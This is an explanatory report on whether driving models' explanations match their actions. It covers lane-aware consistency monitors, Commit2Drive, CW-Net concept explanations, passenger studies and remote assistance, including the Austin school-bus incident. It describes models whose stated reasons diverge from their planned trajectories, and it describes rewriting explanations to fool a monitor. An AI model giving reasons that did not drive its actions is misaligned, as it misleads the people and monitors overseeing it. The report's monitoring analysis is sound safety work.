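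Checking an explanation against a trajectory is difficult because the explanation describes lanes and other road users, while the trajectory is a list of positions. The simplest monitor translates both into labels such as "steer left" and compares them. It caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised false alarms on 13 of the 74 matching pairs. Another monitor uses a language model to judge whether the explanation matches the positions, but the model can't determine from these where the road goes. In one scene, the explanation called for a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road bent right. Measured from the middle of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, as the explanation described.

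The best monitor supplies that missing measurement:

1. Find the lanes the car could follow on a detailed map.
2. Choose the lane that best fits the trajectory, by the smallest sum of squared distances from its centre.
3. Calculate how far the car is to the left or right of that centre at each moment.
4. Give the judge these distances, the car's speed and acceleration, and the sentence. The judge scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

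The same measurement would improve the left-right test by Manalu and colleagues. Here, it helped all four judges:

| Judge | Caught, positions only | Caught, with lane | False alarms, positions only | False alarms, with lane | Median delay, with lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 26 | 21 of 26 | 15 of 74 | 4 of 74 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 21 | 16 | 7 | 3.75 s |
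| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 23 | 28 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 23 | 28 | 22 | 0.10 s |

A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 37.5 m in 3.75 seconds, so a verdict from DeepSeek's model could arrive after the car had passed the crossing. Qwen's would arrive long after the 6.4-second plan had ended. Jev is fast because it picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, but it raised a false alarm on 30% of the matching pairs.

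Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 4 in 74, is high for a car that makes ten plans a second. If that rate held in ordinary driving, a car whose plans all matched its text would raise a false alarm about every two seconds on average.

Waiting for two mismatches in a row can reduce false alarms, and it takes only another tenth of a second of driving. With Qwen as judge, on the 92 pairs with enough history, this cut false alarms from 16 to 2. It also cut the number of mismatches caught from 22 to 15 out of 25. Some of the missed mismatches may have been harmless because the next plan corrected them, but the test scored each plan on its own, so the number is unknown.

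The monitor depends on the text being right. Yu and colleagues removed the unreliable third of the statements by hand, which a moving car can't do. If the text is "keep speed since the road is clear" and the car keeps its speed toward a pedestrian, the monitor detects no mismatch and raises no alarm. With every judge, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but the other two matched their text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have passed them.

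### Choosing an action that fits the plan

A robot that finds a mismatch can also look for a better action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Do What You Say* for a robot arm that writes a plan before each movement. In one task, the arm must put a tin of soup and some butter in a basket. The plan correctly names the soup as the next object, but the arm may grasp the cream cheese instead.

One method generates several possible movements from the same robot model and simulates the result of each. A vision-language model then compares the results with the written plan, and the robot carries out the movement whose result best fits the plan. This raised task success by 8% in familiar settings. On tasks that combined known skills in new ways, the method did up to 15% better than earlier methods. The robot model needed no further training, but the method has to simulate several futures at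 every step. In the simulated tests, copies of the simulator predicted the results, but no such copy exists for a real kitchen.

Applied to the car, the method would generate several trajectories and choose one that slows before the crossing. The text would then influence the action, since a different sentence could lead to a different choice, but this helps only if the sentence is right. Given "keep speed since the road is clear", the method would reject a trajectory that braked for the pedestrian. Wu and colleagues can rely on the text because in their familiar tasks the written plans were correct and most failures came from the movements. Alpamayo 1.5's text is a much weaker basis for choosing a trajectory, since a third of it was unreliable in the sample above.

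### Making the decision binding

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) trains a planner to follow the stated decision. The decision is to stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate, and it comes with a target, as in "slow down to 6 m/s". Software converts this into a code that contains only the decision, the target and the car's current speed. The planner combines the code with information about the scene from the cameras.

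A planner trained in the usual way could ignore the decision code. Each scene in recorded driving has only one trajectory, and the decision label comes from that trajectory. Let P(x, c) be the planner's trajectory for scene x and decision c, and let c\*(x) be the recorded driver's decision. A second planner that ignores c and always produces P(x, c\*(x)) would match the first planner's trajectories and scores on the recordings. Training on recordings alone therefore doesn't favor a planner that uses the decision over one that ignores it. The same argument applies to written reasons when each scene comes with one sentence and one trajectory.

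Zhang and colleagues solve this by creating additional trajectories for the same scene that keep the recorded path and change only the speed. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, their software produces versions that hold 10 m/s, slow to 7 m/s, speed up to 11.5 m/s, or brake to a stop at about 4 m/s². It discards any that would hit another road user or break certain traffic rules, leaving an average of 2.7 permitted decisions per scene. Since the scene is the same each time, the planner can fit all of these trajectories only by using the decision.

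A fixed rule then infers the decision from the planned trajectory. For example, the trajectory counts as slowing down if the speed drops by more than 1 m/s without reaching a stop. On ten simulated routes, the stated decision didn't match the trajectory in 1.8% of frames. For MindDrive, the model Commit2Drive builds on, the figure was 80.1% on the same routes.

The counterfactual test is more informative than a consistency score, which cannot show whether the stated decision influences the planned speed. When the researchers forced a different decision on the planner without changing the scene, Commit2Drive's trajectory followed it in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. A version trained without the additional trajectories followed every forced decision in only 32.4% of frames. The stated decision therefore strongly influences Commit2Drive's planned speed.

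The constraint lengthens each step only from 246 to 260 milliseconds, and the driving score is slightly above MindDrive's published one. But the constraint covers only speed, and it can fail because it is learned. The rule applied to trajectories could catch such failures while the car is driving, without the delay of running a language model, though Zhang and colleagues did not use it that way.

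The constraint also applies only to the current plan. The car replans at every step, and its actual motion over the next 2.5 seconds differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. A passenger who reads "slow down to 6 m/s" may well see the car do something else, even though the text matched the plan at the time.

### When the binding decision is wrong

A planner that obeys a correct decision will also obey a mistaken one. Zhang and colleagues measured collisions over three seconds in recorded scenes, first with the decision taken from the recorded driver and then with one predicted by an earlier version of their decision model:

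| Planner | Recorded driver's decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| Without the additional trajectories | 1.08% | 1.16% |

Following the stated decision closely halves the collision rate when that decision is right. When the decisions came from the model itself, the planner that followed them less closely did slightly better, although the difference is small and that version was trained only once. Making the trajectory follow the text is worthwhile only if the decisions are good enough.

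There are few safeguards against a bad decision. While the car is driving, the software rules out keeping speed or accelerating if the perception system detects a red light for the car's lane, but it has no such rule for pedestrians. If the model chooses "keep speed" as a pedestrian steps out, the planner will probably carry out that decision.

Engineers can let a conventional rule make the decision in such cases. Zhang and colleagues added one rule that orders a stop when a collision is close and another for red lights. Without retraining, the planner carried out 7,372 of the 7,375 decisions these rules made. The driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6, so the rules need work. When a rule makes the decision, the condition that triggered it is a true reason for that decision, as with the record of a safety filter.

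Without such a rule, a system can give a reason that its decision didn't depend on. Commit2Drive gives its decision model sentences about what perception has detected, such as a pedestrian 12 m ahead, but the commitment is only to slow down to 6 m/s. Nothing requires the decision to depend on the pedestrian. A tester would have to remove her from both the sentences and the images to see whether the decision changed.

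For "slowing for a pedestrian", the remedies cover the three claims as follows:

| Remedy | A pedestrian is there | The car is slowing | She is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | Compares the description with the image, in training only | Compares the text with the trajectory, in training only | Checks only that the reason fits |
| Lane-aware monitor | Not checked | Checks the planned trajectory | Not checked |
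| Matching actions to the plan | Not checked | Selects a trajectory that slows | Not checked |
| Commit2Drive | Relies on perception | Trains the planner to obey the decision | Not checked |

### What the car should do when an alarm sounds

An alarm shows that the text and the trajectory disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared both with the recorded driver's decision in scenes where MindDrive's text and trajectory conflicted. Only the text was wrong in 71% of conflicts, only the trajectory in 13%, and both in the remaining 16%. Replacing MindDrive's trajectory with the stated manoeuvre would therefore usually make its driving worse.

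Some exceptions are serious. In one simulated run, MindDrive generated text telling the car to slow rapidly, but the car accelerated into a collision. In another, the model detected a pedestrian and stated that it would maintain its speed, but it planned to accelerate, and the car hit the pedestrian 0.8 seconds later. Following the text might have prevented the first crash, but probably not the second.

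If the explanation and the planned trajectory disagree about speed, the car could follow whichever is slower until it has a new plan. Suppose the explanation is "slow down for the pedestrian" but the trajectory holds 10 m/s. Braking gently at 2 m/s² for one second puts the car only 1 m behind where it would have been and gives it time to make ten more plans. If the explanation is "speed up since the road is clear" but the trajectory brakes, the car should keep braking.

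When a car's explanation is that it will steer left around an obstacle but its planned trajectory goes right, neither side is safer by default, and a path between them would lead straight into the obstacle. The car has to check both paths against the objects it has detected, preferably using sensors that the driving model doesn't use.

The response to an alarm also has to suit the false-alarm rate, because a car that braked hard every few seconds would endanger the traffic behind it. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre. With Opus 5.5 as judge, raising an alarm only at the lowest score caught 7 of the 26 mismatches, with one false alarm. Raising an alarm at any score below 5 caught all 26 but produced about 50 false alarms, which would be acceptable only for marking plans for engineers to review. Yu and colleagues tested the alarms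 on recorded plans, so it is still unknown whether acting on the alarms would make a car safer.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes one system that checks proposed trajectories before the car follows them. If none passes, the system plans a recovery manoeuvre and checks that too. If the manoeuvre also fails, the car brakes conservatively. The braking doesn't have to pass the check, so it comes with less assurance than a plan that did.

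A company could also stop the alarms by rewriting each explanation to match the trajectory. If the trajectory continued toward a pedestrian at the same speed, the explanation would change from "slowing for a pedestrian" to "keeping speed", and the monitor would not raise an alarm. The rewrite could remove the only sign that the trajectory was a mistake.

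## Do explanations help drivers and passengers?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. It might help a driver predict what the car will do next or notice its mistakes sooner, or it might only make her feel better about the ride. These effects don't always occur together. "Slowing for a pedestrian" may reassure a passenger without teaching her anything about the car. A message that exposes a fault may make her safer even though it worries her. Feelings are the easiest effect to measure, since a questionnaire after the ride is enough, but they are the weakest evidence that an explanation prevents harm.

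### Putting concepts inside the planner

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built and tested on a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described the first version, and a later one appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

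The researchers started with a planner, trained on 80 hours of expert driving, that scores candidate trajectories and follows the best one. For each candidate, the network combines the trajectory and the scene into a set of numbers, z. A final layer, R, turns z into a score for how human-like the trajectory is, but a person can't tell from z why the trajectory got that score.

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones, so that

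score = R(z) becomes score = R′(C(z))

C is a classifier that turns z into probabilities for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ calculates the score from those probabilities alone. The researchers trained C on scenes labelled by type, and trained R′ to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that R′ doubles the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" and subtracts the probability of "close to another vehicle":

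| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Keep going | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The car stops, but it would have kept going if the first probability for the stopping trajectory had been 0.05, because that trajectory's score would then have been −0.2. CW-Net has to use the concepts to choose a trajectory, whereas Alpamayo can produce one that doesn't follow the sentence it has just written.

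In simulation, CW-Net performed within 1% of the original planner on every measure. But when its classifier reported that a concept applied, it was right only 23% of the time on average across the concepts. It found 77% of the cases in which a concept did apply. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples, which lets it identify concepts accurately in many settings. However, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results of the Nature paper show classification errors.

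### Three stops on a closed course

Kenny and colleagues then ran CW-Net in a car on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, and a dashboard showed the concept probabilities as percentages. In three situations the driver had the wrong idea of why the car stopped:

| Where the car stopped | Driver's first belief | Concept reading | What the researchers found |
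|---|---|---|---|
| Before a pick-up and drop-off zone | The zone stopped it | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The car moved off once the driver had placed it farther from some parked cars |
| Beside a traffic cone | The cone stopped it | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop | The car stopped in the same place without the cone |
| Near a cyclist | The planner responded to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | A rule-based backup system had stopped the car |

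In the clearest test, the researchers removed only the cone and repeated the drive. The car's speed and the concept reading barely changed, so the cone did not cause the stop. There was no vehicle ahead either, so the reading was wrong about the road, though it still gave information about the planner.

The evidence from the parked cars is weaker because moving the car changes its distance from everything around it, including the zone. According to a footnote, this test also used a variant of the architecture, so the claim that every decision passes through the concepts doesn't necessarily apply to it.

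The case with the cyclist matters most for safety. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit one. The backup system always braked in time, so the driver correctly expected the car to stop in every test. The display made the driver doubt why the car was stopping, and the driver then switched on self-driving mode at lower speeds. It took a later analysis to find the full cause.

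### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful", meaning that the planner scores its trajectories using only the concept probabilities. This claim is stronger than any consistency score can support, because changing the probabilities enough must change the planner's choice. However, it covers only the scoring step, and a driver could easily assume it covers more.

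CW-Net's explanation can name a concept that doesn't match what is on the road. When the car stopped beside a cone, the explanation was "approaching stopped vehicle", but no vehicle was there. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can attribute a stop to this concept but can't explain why the classifier chose it. An engineer who wanted to fix the stop would still have to find out what in the scene the network had misclassified as a vehicle.

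CW-Net reproduced the original planner's driving almost exactly even though its labels were often wrong, so R′ may be using small differences between the probabilities that have little to do with the labels on the dashboard. The dashboard also shows the probabilities for the chosen trajectory only. In the example above, the driver would see 70% and 30%, but the car stopped because those probabilities gave a higher score than the ones for keeping going, which the driver never sees.

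Finally, a system other than the planner may control the car. In Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) writes that if the car brakes, "it’s because a given concept triggered it". This contradicts his description of the cyclist test, in which the backup system braked without a concept triggering it. A display meant to explain the whole car would also have to report the backup system's interventions.

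### Did people understand the car better?

For the 2024 version of the paper, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 participants to see whether other people would change their minds as the safety driver had. Participants followed a simulation of the key events from the three situations. One group saw the CW-Net explanations, and a control group saw generic ones so that both had something to read. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief.

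Participants who saw the CW-Net explanations rated their agreement with the mistaken belief at 3.37 on average (SD 1.63), compared with 5.46 (SD 0.89) in the control group. The difference is 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is very large for a study of this kind. If the control group's ratings followed a bell curve, about 99% of that group would have agreed with the belief more strongly than the average participant who saw the explanations.

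This is good evidence that people understood the concepts and gave up a wrong belief because of them. It is weaker evidence that they could predict what the car would do next, since they only rated a belief about the past. In all three situations, the display also pointed to something the driver had missed. The researchers didn't show anyone concept readings that deliberately misrepresented the planner, so the study can't show whether people would have rejected an unfaithful explanation, and a plausible one might have changed their ratings just as much.

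The studies in the Nature version tested prediction more directly. The Rundown describes one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed results from 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that the concepts improved predictions, including for surprising events in the larger study. But a person was driving the car in that study's recordings. If participants were predicting that person's driving, the concepts can't have caused the car's movements and helped only by describing the scene.

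None of this shows that drivers with the display have fewer crashes. According to The Rundown, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited number of scenarios.

### What people like and what helps them

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 simulator study in which Koo and colleagues compared messages about what the car was doing, messages about why, and messages that gave both. Participants drove more safely with the combined messages but preferred those that gave only the reason. A company that chose its messages by customer ratings could therefore pick the less safe design.

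Kaufman and colleagues studied what happens when the message is wrong. They showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each participant saw nine situations three times, with identical driving and a different explanation each time. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the three versions were:

- correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
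- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The car always drove properly, but people's opinion of it fell with each added error:

| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
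| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the driving fell even though the driving hadn't changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The participants' reaction may have been reasonable, since someone who sees a car confuse a pedestrian with a cyclist has some reason to suspect its perception system and can't know whether the mistake also affects the planner. Confidence fell by another 0.45 points when the car wrongly stated an action that would have caused an accident if carried out.

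The participants evidently noticed many of the errors, but anyone watching the videos could see them. The study didn't test errors that a passenger can't see, such as an explanation that names a pedestrian when the car is really braking for a queue of traffic. It also had no silent version of the videos, so it doesn't show whether a correct explanation is better than none. The participants' average age was under 24, and they watched on a screen with nothing at stake.

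### Too much detail

A detailed explanation gives the passenger more to check and therefore more mistakes to find. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on 39 people at Oxford in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides of about four minutes in a car that described its surroundings and actions aloud.

On one ride the descriptions were deliberately vague, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van and "traffic sign" for a light of any colour. On the other two they were specific, but the researchers introduced perception errors. On the second ride, one of the 22 explanations was wrong because it described a car as a van. On the third, 12 of 24 were wrong. Participants took the rides in different orders. The errors never affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions throughout.

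| Average result | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe (7-point scale) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious (7-point scale) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking control (7-point scale) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt significantly more anxious on the ride with frequent errors than on the rides with rare errors or vague explanations. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decision. The desire to take control was significantly higher with frequent errors than with vague explanations, but not significantly higher than with rare errors.

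Detail alone made little difference to how safe people felt. Omeiza and colleagues write in their abstract that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, but the difference between 4.89 and 4.93 was not statistically significant. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) also found no significant difference in safety or anxiety between vague and specific explanations. Its average rankings match those in Omeiza and colleagues' later paper, so it probably reports the same rides and isn't independent evidence.

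The results are sometimes a reason to prefer vague messages, which keep passengers calm by hiding harmless errors, but these messages hide dangerous errors too. "Vehicle ahead" would sound equally reassuring from a car that misidentified one vehicle in twenty and a car that misidentified half of them. The anxiety in the simulator was needless because the researchers had made the errors harmless, which a passenger on a real road can't assume.

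Like the video study, this one measured participants' feelings rather than their understanding. Participants pressed the button about five times on a ride with 12 wrong explanations, but they had been told to press it when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The number of presses therefore doesn't show how many errors they noticed.

### Explanations that people believe too readily

Drivers may take over unnecessarily if they trust a car too little, or fail to brake if they trust it too much. Explanations can raise or lower that trust. Kaufman and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced excessive reliance on a system and others in which explanations increased it. They also describe work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and to believe the system even when its explanation was wrong.

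Research outside driving is similarly mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studies people and software answering questions together. It cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which teams that saw explanations sometimes deferred to the software without judging its suggestions. In the 2026 experiment, people missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from the software and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they could have been. Too little reliance was the more common error, but the two errors wouldn't be equally harmful on the road.

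*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make decisions with software. Showing a measure of the software's certainty significantly improved people's ability to rely on it when it was right and not when it was wrong, but written explanations did not. That is a reason to test certainty displays in cars, but CW-Net's percentages only give the probability of a label. A driver would be misreading "Close to another vehicle, 72%" if they took it as the chance that the car would handle the situation.

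There is less evidence about people who work beside robots. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, had participants watch incorrect demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and correct the actions to match what the robot would do. The findings suggest that watching these demonstrations and explaining one's predictions helps people remember how the robot behaves. Participants practise predicting the robot's actions instead of reading and accepting an explanation. The study measured what people remembered and did not test whether they would notice sooner that a robot arm was about to hit them.

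### How much road a sentence uses up

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 30 m during a sentence that takes two seconds to read or hear. If the driver waits for the end of the sentence, then needs a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², the distances add up as follows:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Take in the sentence | 2 s | 30 m |
| Decide and move a foot to the brake | 1 s | 15 m |
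| Brake to a stop | 2.5 s | 19 m |
| Total | 5.5 s | 64 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead and the car doesn't respond. A driver who is watching the road and reacts in one second stops after 34 m. A driver who first reads "keeping speed since the road is clear" travels 45 m before braking, so the car hits the pedestrian at full speed. Waiting for a half-second warning tone would add 7.5 m to the first driver's stopping distance, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 4 m/s.

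A spoken message delays the driver's response less if the driver keeps watching the road and acts before the message ends. It causes no delay if it arrives early enough, for example when the car plans to change lanes in ten seconds. But a sudden hazard leaves no time for an early message, and a car that has not detected a pedestrian will not warn the driver about her. Omeiza makes a related point about pictures in the doctoral thesis *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), arguing that a heatmap would hardly prompt a driver or passenger to respond immediately.

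Explanations therefore don't reliably help a driver decide whether to intervene in an emergency. A short signal to take over may help by getting the driver's attention, but it doesn't need to include a reason. A passenger in a driverless car has no brake pedal, so even a perfectly timed explanation may change only how she feels.

The corrections in the CW-Net tests came more slowly. Over a series of runs, the driver noticed that the cyclist reading was low and lowered the starting speed for later runs. At the cone, the researchers could compare runs. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and these tests left time for that. A supervising driver could likewise use explanations between trips to learn where the car brakes unnecessarily or which road users its planner handles badly, and then slow down or take over before reaching them.

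People also have enough time to use an explanation when they review an event afterward. A driver who has stopped safely can look up the recorded reason for a sudden brake, and an engineer can treat that reason as a guess and test it by removing the cone it mentions. Both uses need faithful explanations, because a driver who is misled about how the car behaves will be careful in the wrong places. Software updates can also change that behavior. If one makes the planner respond to cyclists but brake later for parked cars, the company has to tell drivers, or they will keep guarding against the old fault.

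## What can a remote operator check?

A remote assistant often advises a car that has already stopped, and so has time to read a sentence, unlike a driver travelling at 15 m/s. The assistant can also see pictures from the car's cameras, which should make it easier to catch a mistake. But assistants can make mistakes themselves, as one did in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, after the car had correctly stopped.

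### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a street with no barrier between the two directions of traffic. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

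1. A car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached from the opposite direction with nobody inside and stopped for the bus. No other vehicle had stopped before it.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
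6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped in this situation, so the correct answer was yes.

The public record doesn't explain why the assistant got it wrong. The NTSB doesn't describe what the assistant saw or for how long. The assistant may have seen several seconds of video or a single still image, which could catch a flashing light at a moment when it was off. The assistant may also have noticed other cars driving past and concluded that the bus wasn't loading. The report also doesn't state whether the screen showed the car's estimate that the signals were on, or what the car would do after a "No".

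The question is ambiguous because it asks two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, so an investigator with only the question and the answer couldn't tell which mistake the assistant had made.

The NTSB hasn't yet given a probable cause, and its page still listed the case as under investigation in September 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency has added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

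### How a car gets help

In most remote assistance, the vehicle starts the exchange. A driverless truck from the American company Aurora might request help at an unusual road closure. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. His letter is one of seven that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey, who opened an inquiry into remote assistance in February 2026.

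Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the company's remote assistance to phoning a friend. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the car sends a request, sometimes even when it could proceed confidently without help. Software passes the request to an available assistant with the right certification, who answers or suggests a path. The car then decides whether to use the advice. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for another car's request. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean.

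The companies differ in what they show an assistant and what the assistant can do:

| Company | What the assistant receives | What the assistant can send back |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | a specific request from the car | an answer or a suggested path |
| Motional | exterior camera and sensor views, and the car's proposed plan | approval or another path |
| Zoox | the system's view of the scene, its audio and its intended actions | an assessment of the scene or a suggested path |
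| May Mobility | a driving choice that may go beyond the car's pre-approved behaviour | approval or a suggestion |
| Tesla | a request from the car or a rider | advice, a new path, a short nudge forward or back, and in rare cases direct control |

A remote assistant who can see the car's camera images can check whether a pedestrian or a bus is really there. To check what the car is about to do, the assistant also needs to see the car's plan, which the Motional and Zoox systems display. None of these displays can show that a stated reason produced the plan; showing that would take a counterfactual test.

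### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. In its letter to the senator, the company says operators take direct control only after every other intervention has failed. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when an operator takes over, and the operator can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The software must also verify the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

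Remote driving depends much more on the connection than remote assistance does. At 10 mph (4.5 m/s), a driver in the seat who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 6.1 m to stop the car. A remote operator with the same reaction time and braking needs about 8.8 m if the picture takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.3 seconds to return. The low speed limit keeps the difference to 2.7 m, but that is still enough to hit someone standing close to the car. Tesla did not disclose its actual delays.

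Waymo doesn't use remote driving, but it has a tool for moving a stopped car from a lane on a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Ruling out remote driving can delay moving a car that is in the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to move a Waymo car by hand after a shooting in Austin. He needed about 30 seconds to get into the front seat. He then took nearly another minute to disengage the driving system, while in contact with Waymo, and drive the car into a nearby garage. Tesla allows direct remote control to avoid waiting for an emergency worker or a company employee in cases like this.

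### Can the car reject a wrong answer?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that assistants don't monitor the cars and that a car can reject their advice. The first point is a fair correction for anyone who imagines a person watching every journey, and it fits the Austin incident, in which the car stopped before anyone in Michigan was involved. The car's ability to reject advice is harder to rely on as a safeguard.

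Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delayed a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. A car can do this by comparing the suggested path with the road users it has detected, much as a safety filter checks a planner's proposal. In Austin, however, the car had asked the assistant a question of fact. The lane beside the bus may well have been empty, and if so, a collision check would have found nothing wrong. To reject the answer, the car would have had to rely on its own reading of the signals instead of the assistant's.

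It could do that by weighing the answer against its own evidence. Suppose assistants are wrong 2% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. If the car puts the chance that the signals are on at p before it asks, then after a "No" the chance is

0.02·p / (0.02·p + 0.98·(1 − p))

| Chance before the answer | Chance after "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

For a car that started at 99%, the probability that the bus is loading should still be above 50%. Even at 16%, waiting would be the better choice, because it does little harm and children may be crossing. The calculation assumes that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the cause of the car's uncertainty. If both relied on the same blurred image, the assistant's answer should count for less.

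The public doesn't know what estimate the Waymo car had or how its software used the answer. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an assistant answers, so this one might have driven on even without the answer. Waymo had already recalled its cars' software in December 2025 because the cars could pass school buses after slowing or stopping, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that regulators are reviewing the fix.

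If Waymo kept the sensor data and the software version, a counterfactual test could show whether the remote assistant's answer caused the car to pass the bus. Engineers would rerun the scene three times, with "No", with "Yes" and with no answer. If the car passed the bus only after "No", the assistant's answer caused it to go. If it passed the bus every time, the software would have made the same mistake without the assistant's answer.

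Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made a stronger promise than Waymo, writing to Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". But a car can only check guidance against information from its own sensors and software. When that information is uncertain, which is a common reason to ask for help, the car has the least basis for overriding a person's guidance.

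One remedy is to act on a "Yes" immediately and keep the car waiting, but to release it after a "No" only if the car's own detection of the stop arms was weak or a second assistant agreed. The car would then sometimes wait longer than necessary behind a parked bus. Waymo may already do something like this for certain requests, since it withheld the system's specific boundaries from its letter as confidential.

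### Seven companies and their delays

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares the seven companies' letters and answers to follow-up questions. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. The report also found that only Waymo had assistants overseas and that there was no federal standard for delays in remote assistance. On 31 March, Markey announced that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and was preparing legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

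The delay figures are for one direction only, between the vehicle and the assistant. A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) covers these distances in that time:

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.6–2.2 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 2.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 3.9 m |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 ms | 4.7 m |
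| Motional, assistant to car | 80 ms | 1.3 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 ms and Zoox one of 333 ms. Waymo describes its figures as medians, so half of its messages take longer and the slowest could take much longer. The report treats Waymo's figures as averages.

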